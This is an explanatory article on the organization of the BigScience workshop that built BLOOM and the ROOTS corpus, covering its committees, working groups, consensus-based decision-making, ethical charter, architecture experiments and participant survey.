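# How the BigScience workshop was organized: committees, working groups and decisions

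## What BigScience was and what its committees could decide

BigScience was an open research collaboration that ran from January 2021 to the summer of 2022. Its participants, most of them volunteers, built BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte text collection used to train it. Hugging Face, a French-American AI company, started the project with two French institutions, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI, which supplies French researchers with computing time, provides Jean Zay, a public supercomputer outside Paris. IDRIS, a centre of the national research organization CNRS, operates it. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) reports that by June 2022 the project had more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries in 30 working groups.

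The organizers called BigScience a workshop, the word for the small meetings that accompany academic conferences, and gave its committees the names used at such meetings. Several of the committees did not have the roles usually associated with those names.

### Origins

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word. Claire Gardent, a CNRS researcher on BigScience's steering committee, explained in the CNRS News interview *Bigscience* (2022) that the network predicts a word, compares it with the word that actually follows, corrects its internal weights if it was wrong, and repeats this until its predictions are reliable. This takes so much computing that BLOOM's training occupied hundreds of graphics processors for several months, according to GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced*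 (2022).

In 2021 few organizations other than large technology companies had that kind of equipment. VentureBeat (2022) reported that training a model such as Megatron 530B, from Nvidia and Microsoft, could cost millions of dollars. One estimate put the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-3 on a single rented Amazon server at $87,000 a year or more. Researchers who could not train such a model often could not study one either, because OpenAI had licensed GPT-3's source code exclusively to Microsoft and few other models were available to outsiders, apart from those of EleutherAI, an open research group.

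BigScience's founders argued in its *Introduction* that even academics who could use a private model could not answer many questions about its abilities, limits and biases, because they lacked its training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training). They also objected that companies duplicated each other's energy use by training similar models in private, and that the models worked mainly in English.

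In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face, talked with Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a case study by Wolf and other organizers, the three began by discussing what a cluster of nearly 2,700 graphics processors could do for AI research and quickly moved to the idea of training a language model of about 100 billion parameters.

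The founders looked to physics for the form of the project. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs the Large Hadron Collider, an instrument that no single university could build and that physicists around the world use. In a talk about BigScience, Tunstall (2021), who worked on open source at Hugging Face, credited the collider with more than 10,000 researchers from over 100 countries and more than 2,800 papers, and asked whether AI should have similar collaborations. The language model was to be the shared instrument. The comparison is weaker on the institutional side, because CERN is a permanent organization with a budget and staff, while BigScience never became a legal entity and its grant consisted of computing time.

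Members of Hugging Face's science team and French researchers from universities and companies joined the talks, and in February 2021 the group applied for five million GPU hours on Jean Zay (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). ActuIA, an AI news site, described this as a quarter of the machine's capacity. The share was closer to a fifth, since the 2,696 processors that Tunstall counted would supply about 23.6 million hours if they ran continuously for a year. The group received approval for the first half of the project on 19 April.

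According to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders opened the project to researchers abroad only after submitting the application. They chose the workshop form later still, once more than 200 people had joined, and considered it among the most inclusive and flexible structures a research community could use. By then the broad goal, the machine and the size of the request were in place, although most of the eventual participants had not yet joined, and this affected what the committees later had to decide.

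The public kickoff took place online on 28 April 2021, although Akiki and colleagues place the launch event in May. BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021* (2021) shows that the organizers held the same two-hour session twice, once at a time that suited Europe and Asia and once for the Americas. The official workshop year began in May 2021 and ended on 27 May 2022 with a closing workshop in Dublin, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Some working groups continued after then, and BigScience released BLOOM in early July.

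### The committees and their powers

BigScience's page about its own organization placed Thomas Wolf at the head of the formal structure as general chair. It described him, with Requena and Lavallée, as an early driving force behind the idea, but listed no powers for the chair. A separate document on the working groups allowed the organizers, "Thomas Wolf in particular", to ask people not to become chair of a working group, or to step down, if they were less involved than the role required.

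Below the general chair came a steering committee in two parts, with very different memberships and powers.

BigScience's **Scientific Steering Committee** included everyone in the project, about 260 people when the organizers wrote the page, whereas most steering committees are small groups that set an organization's direction. Members received regular news of the project and could advise on any scientific or organizational matter, suggest directions, nominate new members and propose new working groups, but their advice was not binding. The organizers defended the committee's size as a guarantee of diversity, suited to the wide range of questions that language models raise. That is a reasonable argument for having many advisers, but the page provided no vote or other procedure for combining their opinions, so the advice could hardly come from the committee as a body and came instead from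 the individuals who spoke up. Forming a collective opinion must have become harder as more people joined. The organizers counted more than 500 researchers in an article they wrote for VentureBeat later in 2021, and the count had passed 900 by January 2022.

The **Public Infrastructure Steering Committee** consisted of stakeholders in the supercomputer. Its job was to see that BigScience used a public resource for its intended purpose and within its rules, and that the project did some good to the other communities who depended on the machine. Those communities were large: GENCI's president put the number of research projects using Jean Zay at more than 1,000 in mid-2022. Besides giving advice, this committee could veto decisions of the working groups, on three conditions:

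- The decision had to concern how the project used the infrastructure, or what data passed through it.
- Two thirds of the committee had to vote for the veto, so a single unhappy stakeholder could not block anything.
- The power followed the machine. If BigScience moved a significant part of its computing to another supercomputer, the committee's membership could change to match.

The committee could veto a decision but not replace it with its own, and it had no say over matters such as who chaired a group or how to run an event. Under the clause about data, it could in principle have refused any part of the training corpus, because BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay and the whole corpus had to pass through that machine. Akiki and colleagues, who describe the project's governance at some length, report no case in which it did so. At the time, VentureBeat and ActuIA both described a steering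 committee that gave advice, and neither mentioned the veto.

The **Organization Committee**, the collective name for all the working groups, made decisions about the work itself. Anyone in BigScience with some spare time and some interest or expertise in a group's subject could ask to join it, and each group had at least one chair to keep the work moving. In the working-groups document, BigScience left the groups in charge to decide whether the dataset and the model would be open to all or only to researchers who logged in through a portal, and to confirm the licence for the project's software. Despite its similar name, Workshop Organization was just one of the working groups and had no general authority over the others. It planned events, sent out the newsletter, invited members and talked to providers of computing power.

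The last body was a **Program Committee**, the group that reviews submitted papers at an academic conference. BigScience's page marked it "to be created" and listed no members or tasks for it.

On paper, the one committee that included every participant was advisory, and the only formal veto belonged to the people responsible for the public supercomputer that BigScience was borrowing. This was less lopsided than it sounds, because the veto was narrow and protected that machine, and participants could gain the right to make decisions by joining a working group and doing its work. The more serious gap is that the formal structure gave Hugging Face no institutional role. Yet *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on interviews, that the company's chief science officer had the final say in practice.

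### How people joined and what they signed up for

One of the organizers told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience first sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then issued open ones, which brought in around 1,000 participants. The same organizer spent a lot of time looking for people outside the founders' circle and tailoring invitations to fill gaps in the project, for example by asking who in South America might want to take part.

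Akiki and colleagues describe the wider search, for which the organizers listed possible partner organizations: grassroots groups, advocacy groups concerned with the internet and equity, national libraries, and universities with at least one faculty member in language processing. They chose organizations for geographical spread and knowledge of fields such as sociolinguistics and technology regulation. They outlined the project to each contact and said where that person's expertise might fit. Most agreed to a video call, and those who could not join were generally willing to suggest colleagues.

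The organizers contacted the newcomers early, while the newcomers could still influence the project's aims and methods. They wanted to avoid what critics call helicopter research, in which a few well-funded institutions build resources about other people's languages but keep the direction and ownership for themselves. The founders' networks still mattered, however. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, interviewed leaders of BigScience and two other open AI communities and found that prominent members and well-known sponsors were important in how people discovered all three. BigScience also used local events, such as data hackathons, to reach more people.

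BigScience restricted who could join, although Ding and colleagues describe all three communities as open to any interested participant. According to its page about joining, BigScience admitted people with a research affiliation, in a university or a company, whose daily work included publishing in peer-reviewed venues, and people whose technical or professional expertise was relevant to the social side of the project. The second condition let in lawyers and others from outside AI research. It is unclear how strictly the organizers checked credentials. They warned that the workshop was a poor place to learn about AI or find a mentor, since it had no mentoring programme, and pointed beginners to a mailing list for public events. Everyone who joined filled in a form and signed a code of conduct, according to BigScience's *Participants*. They could then enter a working group just by adding their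 name to its list in a shared document.

Newcomers could choose how much to take on. The working-groups document described the time needed in words and not in hours:

| Role | What the person did | Time asked |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Read a newsletter every two weeks and gave feedback; everyone held this role by default | Light |
| Working-group participant | Advised on, designed or built part of the dataset, model, tools or events | Medium, depending on the group |
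| Chair or co-chair | Coordinated a group and organized its decisions | More significant, depending on the group |
| Attendant | Helped with a task under a working group's guidelines, or came to events | As much as the person liked |

The entry conditions applied to the first three roles. Tunstall's slides presented the role of attendant as open to anyone, including beginners and people outside research, so the general public could take part in BigScience, though attendants followed guidelines that others had written.

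The chairs carried the most risk for the project, because a volunteer effort with a fixed allotment of computing time needed every group to produce something. If nobody else in a group was active, its chairs had to complete a bare-bones version of the task themselves. For the dataset groups, that meant gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chairs also wrote regular summaries, attended meetings of all the chairs, kept the material for newcomers up to date and made sure discussion stayed respectful. A group could comfortably have three or four chairs.

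Most chairs volunteered. Where nobody did, the Workshop Organization group approached people with suitable skills. To help diversify the leadership, it also asked participants what would make it easier for them to serve. Existing chairs had a say in whether to accept additional ones, and if a choice remained, the Workshop Organization group voted. Ding and colleagues note that Hugging Face hired people for some leadership posts. The organizers put the practical success of the project ahead of any individual's wish to be a chair, and they apologized in advance for "a certain degree of arbitrariness" in the selection.

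## The working groups and how their work fitted together

A participant who found no group for a subject could propose one. The shared working-groups document included a template with five headings: scope, resources for newcomers, members, chairs and current status. The proposer copied it into a section for new ideas, filled in at least the scope, and could offer to chair the group. The organizers asked people to make these changes as suggested edits, which notified the organizers.

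The document sets no vote or test for new groups, but a proposal needed people to take part. One participant suggested a group on code-mixing, the way multilingual speakers combine languages such as Hindi and English, and noted that most existing datasets had fewer than 10,000 samples. The proposal had a specific scope, but nobody had signed up as a member or chair, and code-mixing does not appear among the groups that BigScience later listed.

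### From 10 groups to 30

Before the public launch, the organizers defined 10 groups to match the expertise and interests of the people who had already joined. They then invited participants to start others as newcomers brought different knowledge, according to Akiki and colleagues, and the number eventually reached 30. Some of the growth came from groups dividing. The modeling group split into six task forces after a brainstorming session at the kickoff, and two of them (architecture design and scaling laws) later merged. The document's entry for dataset creation gives the number of groups as three but describes five, apparently because people added legal scholarship and privacy later, under data governance.

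The organizers urged people to join more than one group so that experience and information would spread. Many did, and one person's name is on 22 of the document's membership lists. People joined just by typing their names, and nobody could have worked seriously on all of those subjects, so the lists are better evidence of interest than of work. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released products from 365 of the more than 1,200 people who registered. Overlapping membership could still be useful. For example, all four chairs of the legal and ethical scholarship group also belonged to the model-sharing group, which had to prepare the policy for releasing BLOOM.

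The document describes a changing project at one moment, and parts of it are inconsistent. Its contents page lists Victor Sanh and Stephen Bach as chairs of the prompting group, but the group's own entry reads "No chair yet". The group on historical texts has a full entry but is missing from the contents page. The tokenization and interpretability groups had no resources to offer newcomers. *Tokenization*, a separate BigScience page, describes the tokenization group at the same early stage, with two chairs and a discussion that had only just begun. Yet *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the project's main paper on the model, credits a tokenization team with the system that BLOOM uses and with a history of the field, so a bare entry in the document is poor evidence that a group did nothing.

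The count of 30 also depends on which list is used. The document describes 26 groups, not counting the three umbrella entries for data, modeling and evaluation. The journal version of the main paper, *BLOOM* (2024), has a diagram of 30. The diagram omits the privacy and mathematics groups and adds six others: data analysis, data preparation, hackathons, the model card, media and a "Bloom Book". *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, by Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, confirms that the privacy group existed, naming it as one of four groups behind the training data.

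### What each group did

The groups and tasks in the table come from the working-groups document, and most of the products come from Le Scao and colleagues. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a word or part of one. A prompt is the written instruction or question a user gives the model.

| Group | Task | One product |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Decide how to manage the data and respect the rights of the people in it | Standard agreement between data providers and hosts |
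| Legal and ethical scholarship | Study the legal questions and advise data governance | Legal playbook for language researchers |
| Privacy | Protect personal information in the data, the model and its uses | Redaction of personal details from web text |
| Data sourcing | Choose languages and find varied texts in them | BigScience Catalogue, with 252 sources |
| Data tooling | Build tools to collect and clean text | Published code for preparing ROOTS |
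| Architecture and scaling | Compare model designs and find the best size for the computing budget | Published comparison of designs and training objectives |
| Metadata | Help the model learn from the circumstances in which people wrote a text | None named in the main paper |
| Multilinguality (modeling) | Keep the model capable beyond English | xP3, prompts for tasks in 46 languages |
| Prompting | Make the model better at tasks that it knows only from an instruction | P3, more than 2,000 prompts in English |
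| Retrieval | Explore whether the model should look up outside text | None named in the main paper |
| Tokenization | Divide text into tokens | Tokenizer with a vocabulary of 250,680 |
| Extrinsic evaluation | Choose tests of practical tasks | Translation tests |
| Intrinsic evaluation | Test what the model represents about language and the world | Grammar tests in 17 languages |
| Few-shot evaluation | Test the model on unfamiliar material with few or no examples | Open-source software for tests with prompts |
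| Bias and fairness evaluation | Test for bias and for risks to people | Stereotype test in English and French |
| Multilingual evaluation | Make sure that the tests cover enough languages | Summarization tests in nine languages |
| Engineering | Train the model on several hundred processors | BLOOM's training run |
| Carbon footprint | Estimate emissions and propose ways to cut them | Estimate of 81 tons of CO₂ equivalent for training BLOOM |
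| Model sharing | Prepare policies and tools for the release | BLOOM's licence, with 13 restrictions on use |
| Workshop organization | Structure the project and run events and communication | Newsletter and project-wide events |

Some of these pairings are looser than they look in a table, because Le Scao and colleagues credit people by broad area. For example, they list the people who worked on xP3 under prompting and treat evaluation as a single category. Akiki and colleagues count the licence among the results of the ethical and legal work, although the model-sharing group was formally responsible for sharing policy. The same people were in both groups, so the boundary probably mattered little.

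The prompting group produced the work that other groups used most widely. Its members held hackathons to write prompts for more than 170 existing datasets and built a tool, PromptSource, for creating and sharing them. They used part of the collection to train T0, a model that could perform types of task it had not been trained on and that outperformed models about ten times its size that lacked such training. The architecture group used T0's test tasks to compare designs. The evaluation groups wrote their prompts in PromptSource and connected it to testing software from EleutherAI.

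The five evaluation groups coordinated more simply, by filling in one spreadsheet of existing tests. They planned to publish it as a resource and then cut it down to a list short enough that a change in the scores would be easy to interpret.

### The groups that BLOOM needed and the ones that widened the project

Akiki and colleagues conclude that a bare-bones project could have trained a multilingual model with only some of the modeling groups, the engineering group and people to filter an existing collection such as OSCAR, a set of texts in many languages extracted from Common Crawl. Tokenization is part of the necessary modeling work, although a minimal project might have reused an existing tokenizer, just as GPT-3 and Meta's OPT use GPT-2's English one.

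By that standard, BLOOM could have existed without most of the 30 groups, but it would have been a rather different model. Participants selected and documented the sources that make up 62% of ROOTS, and OSCAR supplies the other 38%. Akiki and colleagues also argue that the minimal version would have missed the aims of responsibility and inclusion that motivated the project. Being in the modeling area did not make a group essential, since Le Scao and colleagues describe no part of BLOOM that came from the metadata or retrieval groups.

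Three groups worked in specialist fields. The biomedical group handled only medical text, covering everything from finding data to evaluation and privacy, and hoped to draw its members from the other groups. The historical texts group dealt with problems that are rare in modern web pages, such as errors from scanning old print and words whose meaning has shifted. The mathematics group wanted to build a public collection of theorem-proving data and train a model on it, but it was still planning when BigScience wrote the group's entry, and the main paper mentions no product from it.

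The biomedical and historical groups branched off as projects of their own. According to Akiki and colleagues, the organizers wanted this because it let participants decide what they would gain from BigScience, instead of only contributing their skills. The branches kept some connection to the rest of the workshop. For example, Le Scao and colleagues cite a paper, co-written by both chairs of the historical group, that tested the BigScience model T0 on historical texts.

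Other projects followed BigScience. Akiki and colleagues name BigCode, which works on language models for programming code; BigLAM; and a consortium on models for speech and text with funding from the European Commission. BigLAM, an initiative of Hugging Face and BigScience, creates open resources for libraries, archives and museums. The historical group had named those institutions in its scope, so the group may well have been a forerunner of BigLAM, but Akiki and colleagues do not trace BigLAM back to it.

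Two groups were meant to work across all the others. The interpretability group planned tools to help the others find faults and biases in the model. The social impact group called itself a meta-group. BigScience left each working group responsible for the social effects of its own decisions and asked the meta-group to share skills between them, suggest common guidelines and compare the problems they met. It is hard to tell how much the meta-group achieved, since a group that exists to raise questions may produce little under its own name. The clearest product of cooperation across groups is BLOOM's model card, which sets out the model's specifications, intended uses and limits. Participants from several groups wrote most of it in live discussions, section by section.

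The carbon footprint group also had to consider work outside its own subject. It estimated that the final training run produced about 37% of the emissions from BigScience's computing, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest.

### From text source to training run

The work on ROOTS shows most clearly how the groups depended on one another. Ideally, each step would have finished before the next began, but the groups had to do much of the work in parallel to meet the deadline for using Jean Zay.

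**Governance.** The project first had to decide how to treat other people's text. BigScience's *Data Governance* lists the values that participants agreed on, including individuals' right to control who sees their personal information and groups' right to control whether public collections include their language data. With advice from the legal scholars, the governance group designed an international network of organizations that would hold data under agreements with its providers. The group could not establish the whole network before training started, but it handed on a set of working rules: ask providers for permission where possible, keep sources separate until late in the processing so that each stayed traceable, and decide source by source what to publish. BigScience sought permission from the French newspaper *Le Monde*, among others. It was able to redistribute 223 of the 498 datasets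 in ROOTS.

**Sourcing.** The sourcing group began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting the sources and guiding the processing. The group held hackathons with communities such as Machine Learning Tokyo and Masakhane, which works on African languages. Participants entered descriptions of sources in the catalogue, which had 252 entries, with at least 21 for each language category. The group passed on this documented list of sources, but the texts themselves still had to be obtained.

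**Tooling.** Volunteers gathered the texts on Hugging Face's platform in another open hackathon. Laurençon and colleagues describe how the data teams then converted every document to a format with two fields, one for the text and one with enough information to trace it to its source, as the governance rules required. For websites, the teams combined 192 addresses from the catalogue with 456 that participants had suggested and removed the duplicates. They searched for the remaining 614 in Common Crawl's archive and got usable text from 539.

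Fluent speakers chose the cleaning thresholds for their own languages, using a tool that showed what each filter did to a document. Some errors still got through, including a bug that excluded all program code except files under the GPL, one family of open-source licences. The collected data was also about a third short of what the computing budget required, which was one reason for adding OSCAR.

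The privacy group was assigned to deal with personal information in the final training data. But Le Scao and colleagues report that BigScience redacted details such as social security numbers from OSCAR, which it considered the riskiest source. It used automatic search patterns and accepted that they would sometimes remove harmless text. The sources that participants had chosen, which made up most of the corpus, were apparently not redacted this way.

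The tokenization group found a fault in ROOTS while training its tokenizer on a sample of the data. Some documents contained so much duplicated text that early versions of the tokenizer stored entire web addresses as single tokens. The group removed the repeated lines from its sample and trained the tokenizer again. To check that it served every language well, the group counted how many pieces it split each word into and compared the result with tokenizers built for one language, aiming to stay within 10 percentage points. Of the six languages in the published comparison, only Arabic missed this target, with 13% more pieces.

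The engineers' needs also affected the vocabulary's size, which had to be a multiple of 128 for the processors to run efficiently. The vocabulary had 250,680 entries, plus 200 spare places for uses such as marking deleted private information, for a total of 250,880, or 1,960 times 128.

**Engineering.** The engineers received a design from the architecture group and about 341 billion tokens of text. They trained BLOOM on 384 graphics processors for about three and a half months, using software that combined tools from Nvidia and Microsoft. Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, which operated the Jean Zay supercomputer, was a member of the group. For most other participants, this was the least open stage. BigScience warned that joining the group did not bring direct access to Jean Zay, because France restricted who could use it. Volunteers without an account could discuss how to train BLOOM but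 could not run the training themselves.

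## How the groups coordinated and reached decisions

Most of the project's conversation took place on Slack, a workplace chat service, in Hugging Face's company workspace. Akiki and colleagues explain that participants joined as guests and had access only to the channels of the working groups they had signed up for.

Groups kept their working papers in a shared Google Drive folder, which everyone could read by default and a group's own members could edit. People also discussed drafts in comments beside the text. Many participants came from open-source software, and they made many of the technical decisions on GitHub, a code-sharing site where one programmer proposes a change and others review it before it is accepted.

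Three more channels connected the groups. The chairs held a joint call every two weeks, the organizers sent everyone a newsletter, and the whole project met at six live events, including the kickoff and the closing workshop.

The organizers relied mainly on written communication so that more people could take part. A volunteer who was asleep or at work during a meeting could still read a proposal and answer it the next day. But the organizers found they needed live meetings to convey more nuanced points, and the meetings were hard to arrange with participants on every continent.

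### The consensus rule and the chairs

BigScience's stated rule was that before a decision went ahead, participants would address all concerns from people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. Even one such person could require an answer to an objection, whereas a majority vote would have let the others overrule it. The answer did not have to be a concession, so the rule did not require unanimity. Akiki and colleagues do not say who judged whether a concern had received enough attention, or what happened if people still disagreed.

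The rule could work only if the people affected by a decision heard about it in time, and many of them were not in the relevant Slack channel. The organizers made the chairs responsible for coordinating with one another so that people elsewhere in the project knew when a group was discussing something relevant to them. For example, a tokenization group working alone could easily have picked a vocabulary size that did not suit the engineers' processors.

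Chairs were supposed to make members of their groups feel free to propose ideas. They also had a duty to do a bare-bones version of the work if nobody else did. This covered for absent volunteers, which the consensus rule could not do because it only gave objectors a hearing.

The selection of chairs was an exception to the consensus rule. Candidates volunteered and current chairs had a say, but the Workshop Organization group settled any remaining choice by vote. BigScience's working-groups document lists 16 members of that group, 10 of whom chaired a group or a wider area, so existing leaders had a large part in choosing new ones. One of the 10, Thomas Wolf, also had a separate power to refuse or remove chairs.

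### Agreeing on an ethical charter

Reaching consensus on the ethical charter was difficult because people from many countries and professions had to define the values they shared. The drafters started from value pluralism, the view that people may rank values differently without dismissing any of them. They combined it with the Confucian idea of harmony, which assumes that the parties differ.

They also distinguished intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake and were meant to last, from extrinsic values, which are means to those ends and can change. For example, inclusivity was an intrinsic value, and working across disciplines was a means to it. This probably made agreement easier, since participants could accept the ends and still argue about the means later.

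Discussions about the definitions became emotional. The drafters therefore alternated between live meetings every two weeks, where people could talk through their differences, and periods of written discussion on Slack and in document comments. Getting people involved took considerable effort, but participation rose once there was a first draft to react to. According to the charter, experts in applied ethics and law then made a final revision.

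The drafters used a questionnaire to adopt the latest version of the ethical charter. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that this left less room to discuss individual points, but it reached collaborators who didn't have time to join ethical debates. They do not report how many people replied or how much agreement the drafters required, so the questionnaire is better evidence that the drafters consulted widely than that people across the project agreed.

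BigScience described consensus as an aim in its charter. Any member who did not share one of the charter's values had the right to object "at appropriate times and places", and BigScience planned to revise the text when necessary. BigScience also intended the charter to guide more specific documents, and working groups later adapted its values to their own problems.

### Choosing BLOOM's architecture

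The architecture group could settle more of its questions by experiment. It had one million hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and it tested its options on much smaller models first (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*).

The group could not try every possible design. *BLOOM*, the main paper, explains that the group decided against copying an existing model exactly and concentrated on designs that had already worked at large sizes and had good public software. It left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, because there was no widely used software for training them at scale on graphics processors.

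Participants compared two model designs at a scale of 6.7 billion parameters. A decoder-only model predicts each token from the ones before it, while an encoder-decoder model processes the whole input before writing an output. Decoder-only models trained to predict the next token were best at unfamiliar tasks immediately after training, so the group chose that design.

For most other choices, the group trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and compared versions that differed in one respect. It tested them on 27 tasks without giving them any examples, because few users could retrain a model as large as BLOOM for a particular task. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The scores below are comparable only within a row, because the training text and length of training varied between experiments.

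| Choice | Average score (%) | Used in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| How the model tracks word order | ALiBi 43.70; learned positions 41.71; rotary positions 41.46; nothing 41.23 | ALiBi |
| Activation function (the formula that transforms signals inside the network) | SwiGLU 42.95; GELU 42.79 | GELU |
| Extra normalization (rescaling of the numbers that enter the network) | Without 43.46; with 42.24 | With |
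| Training languages, tested in English | English only 41.72; 13 languages 38.55 | Many languages |

BLOOM used the best-scoring option in only one of these four rows. ALiBi, which makes a model give less weight to more distant words, clearly beat the alternatives. One of its inventors, Ofir Press, was a member of the group, so it helped that the group published the scores, models and code.

The group had other reasons for the remaining three choices:

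- **Speed.** SwiGLU scored slightly higher than GELU but at first ran more slowly. Further tests traced the delay to a layer size of 5,456, which did not divide evenly among the processor's units. The group then recommended SwiGLU for future models, but BLOOM kept GELU.
- **Stability.** The extra normalization lowered the score by 1.2 points. However, it had made training much more stable in early runs with a 104-billion-parameter model, and the group wanted to avoid breakdowns in the final run. It may have been unnecessary, because the early runs stored numbers in a different format from the one used for BLOOM.
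- **Purpose.** Adding other languages lowered the English score by about three points. The experiment could measure this cost but could not show whether it was worth paying. BigScience had set out to build a multilingual model, so it accepted the loss.

The group also had to choose the model's size. It used a common approximation, C = 6ND, where C is the total computation, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the budget fixes C, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as much text. The group measured how prediction error fell in smaller models as their size and computation increased, then extended that trend to estimate the best balance between parameters and training text. The final run used 384 processors for three and a half months, or about 980,000 processor-hours, which was close to the budget.

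Later research found that model behavior changes above 6.7 billion parameters, so some conclusions from the 1.3-billion-parameter models may not have applied to BLOOM. Repeating each comparison at full size would have exceeded the budget many times over.

The group published the notes from its weekly meetings. Its two chairs, Julien Launay and Iz Beltagy, supervised the research. Neither worked at Hugging Face, but the company employed 8 of the paper's 19 authors, including four of the five who shared credit as lead contributors. People from other organizations could therefore direct the work even though Hugging Face staff apparently did much of it. BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience's page on the run.

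### What the deadline did to consensus

The data groups had more trouble with the timetable because their tasks depended on one another. The groups also could not rely much on earlier work, since language models and their datasets had grown so quickly. Akiki and colleagues describe an ideal order in which participants would even have analysed the prepared texts and used the results to improve the governance rules.

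The limited time on the Jean Zay supercomputer forced the groups to work in parallel, "with more or less success depending on the aspects". This made consensus harder to apply. For example, if volunteers start collecting texts before the governance rules are ready, a later concern about permission may mean discarding their work. The group can still address the concern, but it has fewer practical options.

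BigScience had no funds for wages, so it could not pay people to work faster, and its volunteers had deadlines in their own jobs. Akiki and colleagues report that when the project had to make a decision or reach a milestone by a certain date, Hugging Face often solved this problem by committing its own resources. Two of the company's employees, one full-time and one part-time, served as technical programme managers. The organizers thought it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved as much without Hugging Face's help.

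### Government by committee and the final say

For a study published in September 2025, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They classify BigScience as a "company-sponsored grassroots project", in which a company coordinates a large volunteer community and keeps a strong influence over it. They report that Hugging Face's chief science officer, the post Wolf held, had the final say, that between 12 and 45 people from the company worked on BigScience full-time, and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators.

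This is very different from the consensus rule. It also differs from the same study's review of earlier research, which describes BigScience as an example of informal governance spread across everyone involved.

Most of the detail about BigScience seems to come from one interviewee recalling events from several years earlier. Linåker and colleagues warn that interviewees may misremember or make their projects look better than they were, although they sent the results to the interviewees to check. The report of a final decider is fairly credible, because someone who wanted to make BigScience look good would more likely have played down the company's power than exaggerated it. The statement about the administrators probably refers to formal dealings, because Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS was a member of the engineering group.

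An interviewee from EleutherAI complained instead that running BigScience by committee took a lot of work and time. "Committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus," the interviewee said, arguing that a decision meant to guide dozens of people depends more on compromise than on agreement. At EleutherAI, the core team has the last word on two widely used software libraries, where a careless change could disrupt thousands of users, but volunteers can organize their own projects.

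The organizers made their case for consensus in 2022, when Akiki and colleagues presented it, along with the charter and the code of conduct, as a way to include people. The organizers wanted to avoid training a model first and asking questions about it later. They also thought the informal structure helped people in industry to join, because an established consortium might have required formal approval from their managers. Another, practical argument for consensus is that BigScience depended on unpaid volunteers, who could leave if the project ignored them.

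Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that deciding by committee was difficult, and these arguments are not evidence that it was efficient. EleutherAI's method suits software that already has many users who need it to stay consistent. BigScience had more reason to accept slow discussion because it had to decide what to build, and for whom, with people who had mostly never worked together.

Accounts of slow committees and of a powerful final decider can both be accurate. The groups worked through most questions themselves, Hugging Face supplied staff when a deadline approached, and Wolf could settle a matter if necessary. Neither Linåker and colleagues nor Akiki and colleagues report a case in which he overruled a group. The EleutherAI complaint about slow committees also suggests that he used his authority sparingly, since frequent intervention would probably have made decisions faster.

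BigScience published the consensus rule and the supercomputer stakeholders' veto but not Wolf's final say, which made the arrangement less fair to participants than it could have been. Someone with an objection could not tell from the rules when discussion would end or who could end it. The BigScience interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the follow-up project, BigCode, learned from what had not worked, with more direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups.

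## What participants and organizers learned

### Who took part

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but Akiki and colleagues could identify only 365 of them, about 30%, as direct contributors to its released products. They located 308 of these contributors, who lived in 38 countries.

Other counts of countries are much larger. Jernite and colleagues gave 60 in June 2022, and Linåker and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, give 66, along with more than 250 organizations. In its July 2022 announcement, quoted by BigDATAwire (2022), BigScience also described BLOOM as the result of a collaboration of record size.

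These figures do not necessarily conflict. The larger ones seem to cover everyone who signed up, while the 38 countries cover only people whose contributions were traced and whose locations were known. Akiki and colleagues counted countries of residence, so a Nigerian researcher living in Paris would have counted towards France. Their figure is therefore the better guide to where people did the work, though the larger ones show how widely the invitation spread.

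The largest group of traced contributors lived in the United States. Akiki and colleagues name 30 of the places where contributors lived, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana in Africa. Brazil is the only South American country they name, although the organizers had made a particular effort to find people in South America.

The tracing missed some useful work. Akiki and colleagues do not explain their method, but it is much easier to find a name on a paper or a code change than the person whose objection changed a group's mind during a call. They also counted only contributions to released products, which could exclude people who explored an idea that BLOOM didn't use. Ding and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used GitHub records to list some of the members' countries, since a lawyer who worked in shared documents might never have used GitHub. So 365 is a minimum, and not all of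 the 835 or more other people who registered were dropouts.

### The closing survey

The organizers surveyed participants at the end of the project, and 24 people replied, equal to 2% of those who had registered. Even if all 24 were among the 365 traced contributors, they would make up less than 7% of that group.

Most respondents had volunteered because they wanted to learn or believed in the project's goals. Most had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics, statistics or law. Few came from outside computing, and most said they had worked with other computer scientists. This is a modest mix of disciplines for a project that recruited lawyers, ethicists and social scientists to work alongside engineers, although those recruits may have been less likely to respond.

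Respondents rated communication within their working groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. This may be partly because participants could open only the Slack channels of groups they had joined. People who joined late also had trouble navigating the many groups and channels. Some respondents disliked the dominance of English, which Akiki and colleagues thought might be difficult to change.

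When the organizers asked what a future project should do differently, most answers were requests for more steering, a chance to join earlier and more funding. Respondents still rated BigScience highly, and most thought it had achieved nearly all its goals, if imperfectly. Almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out.

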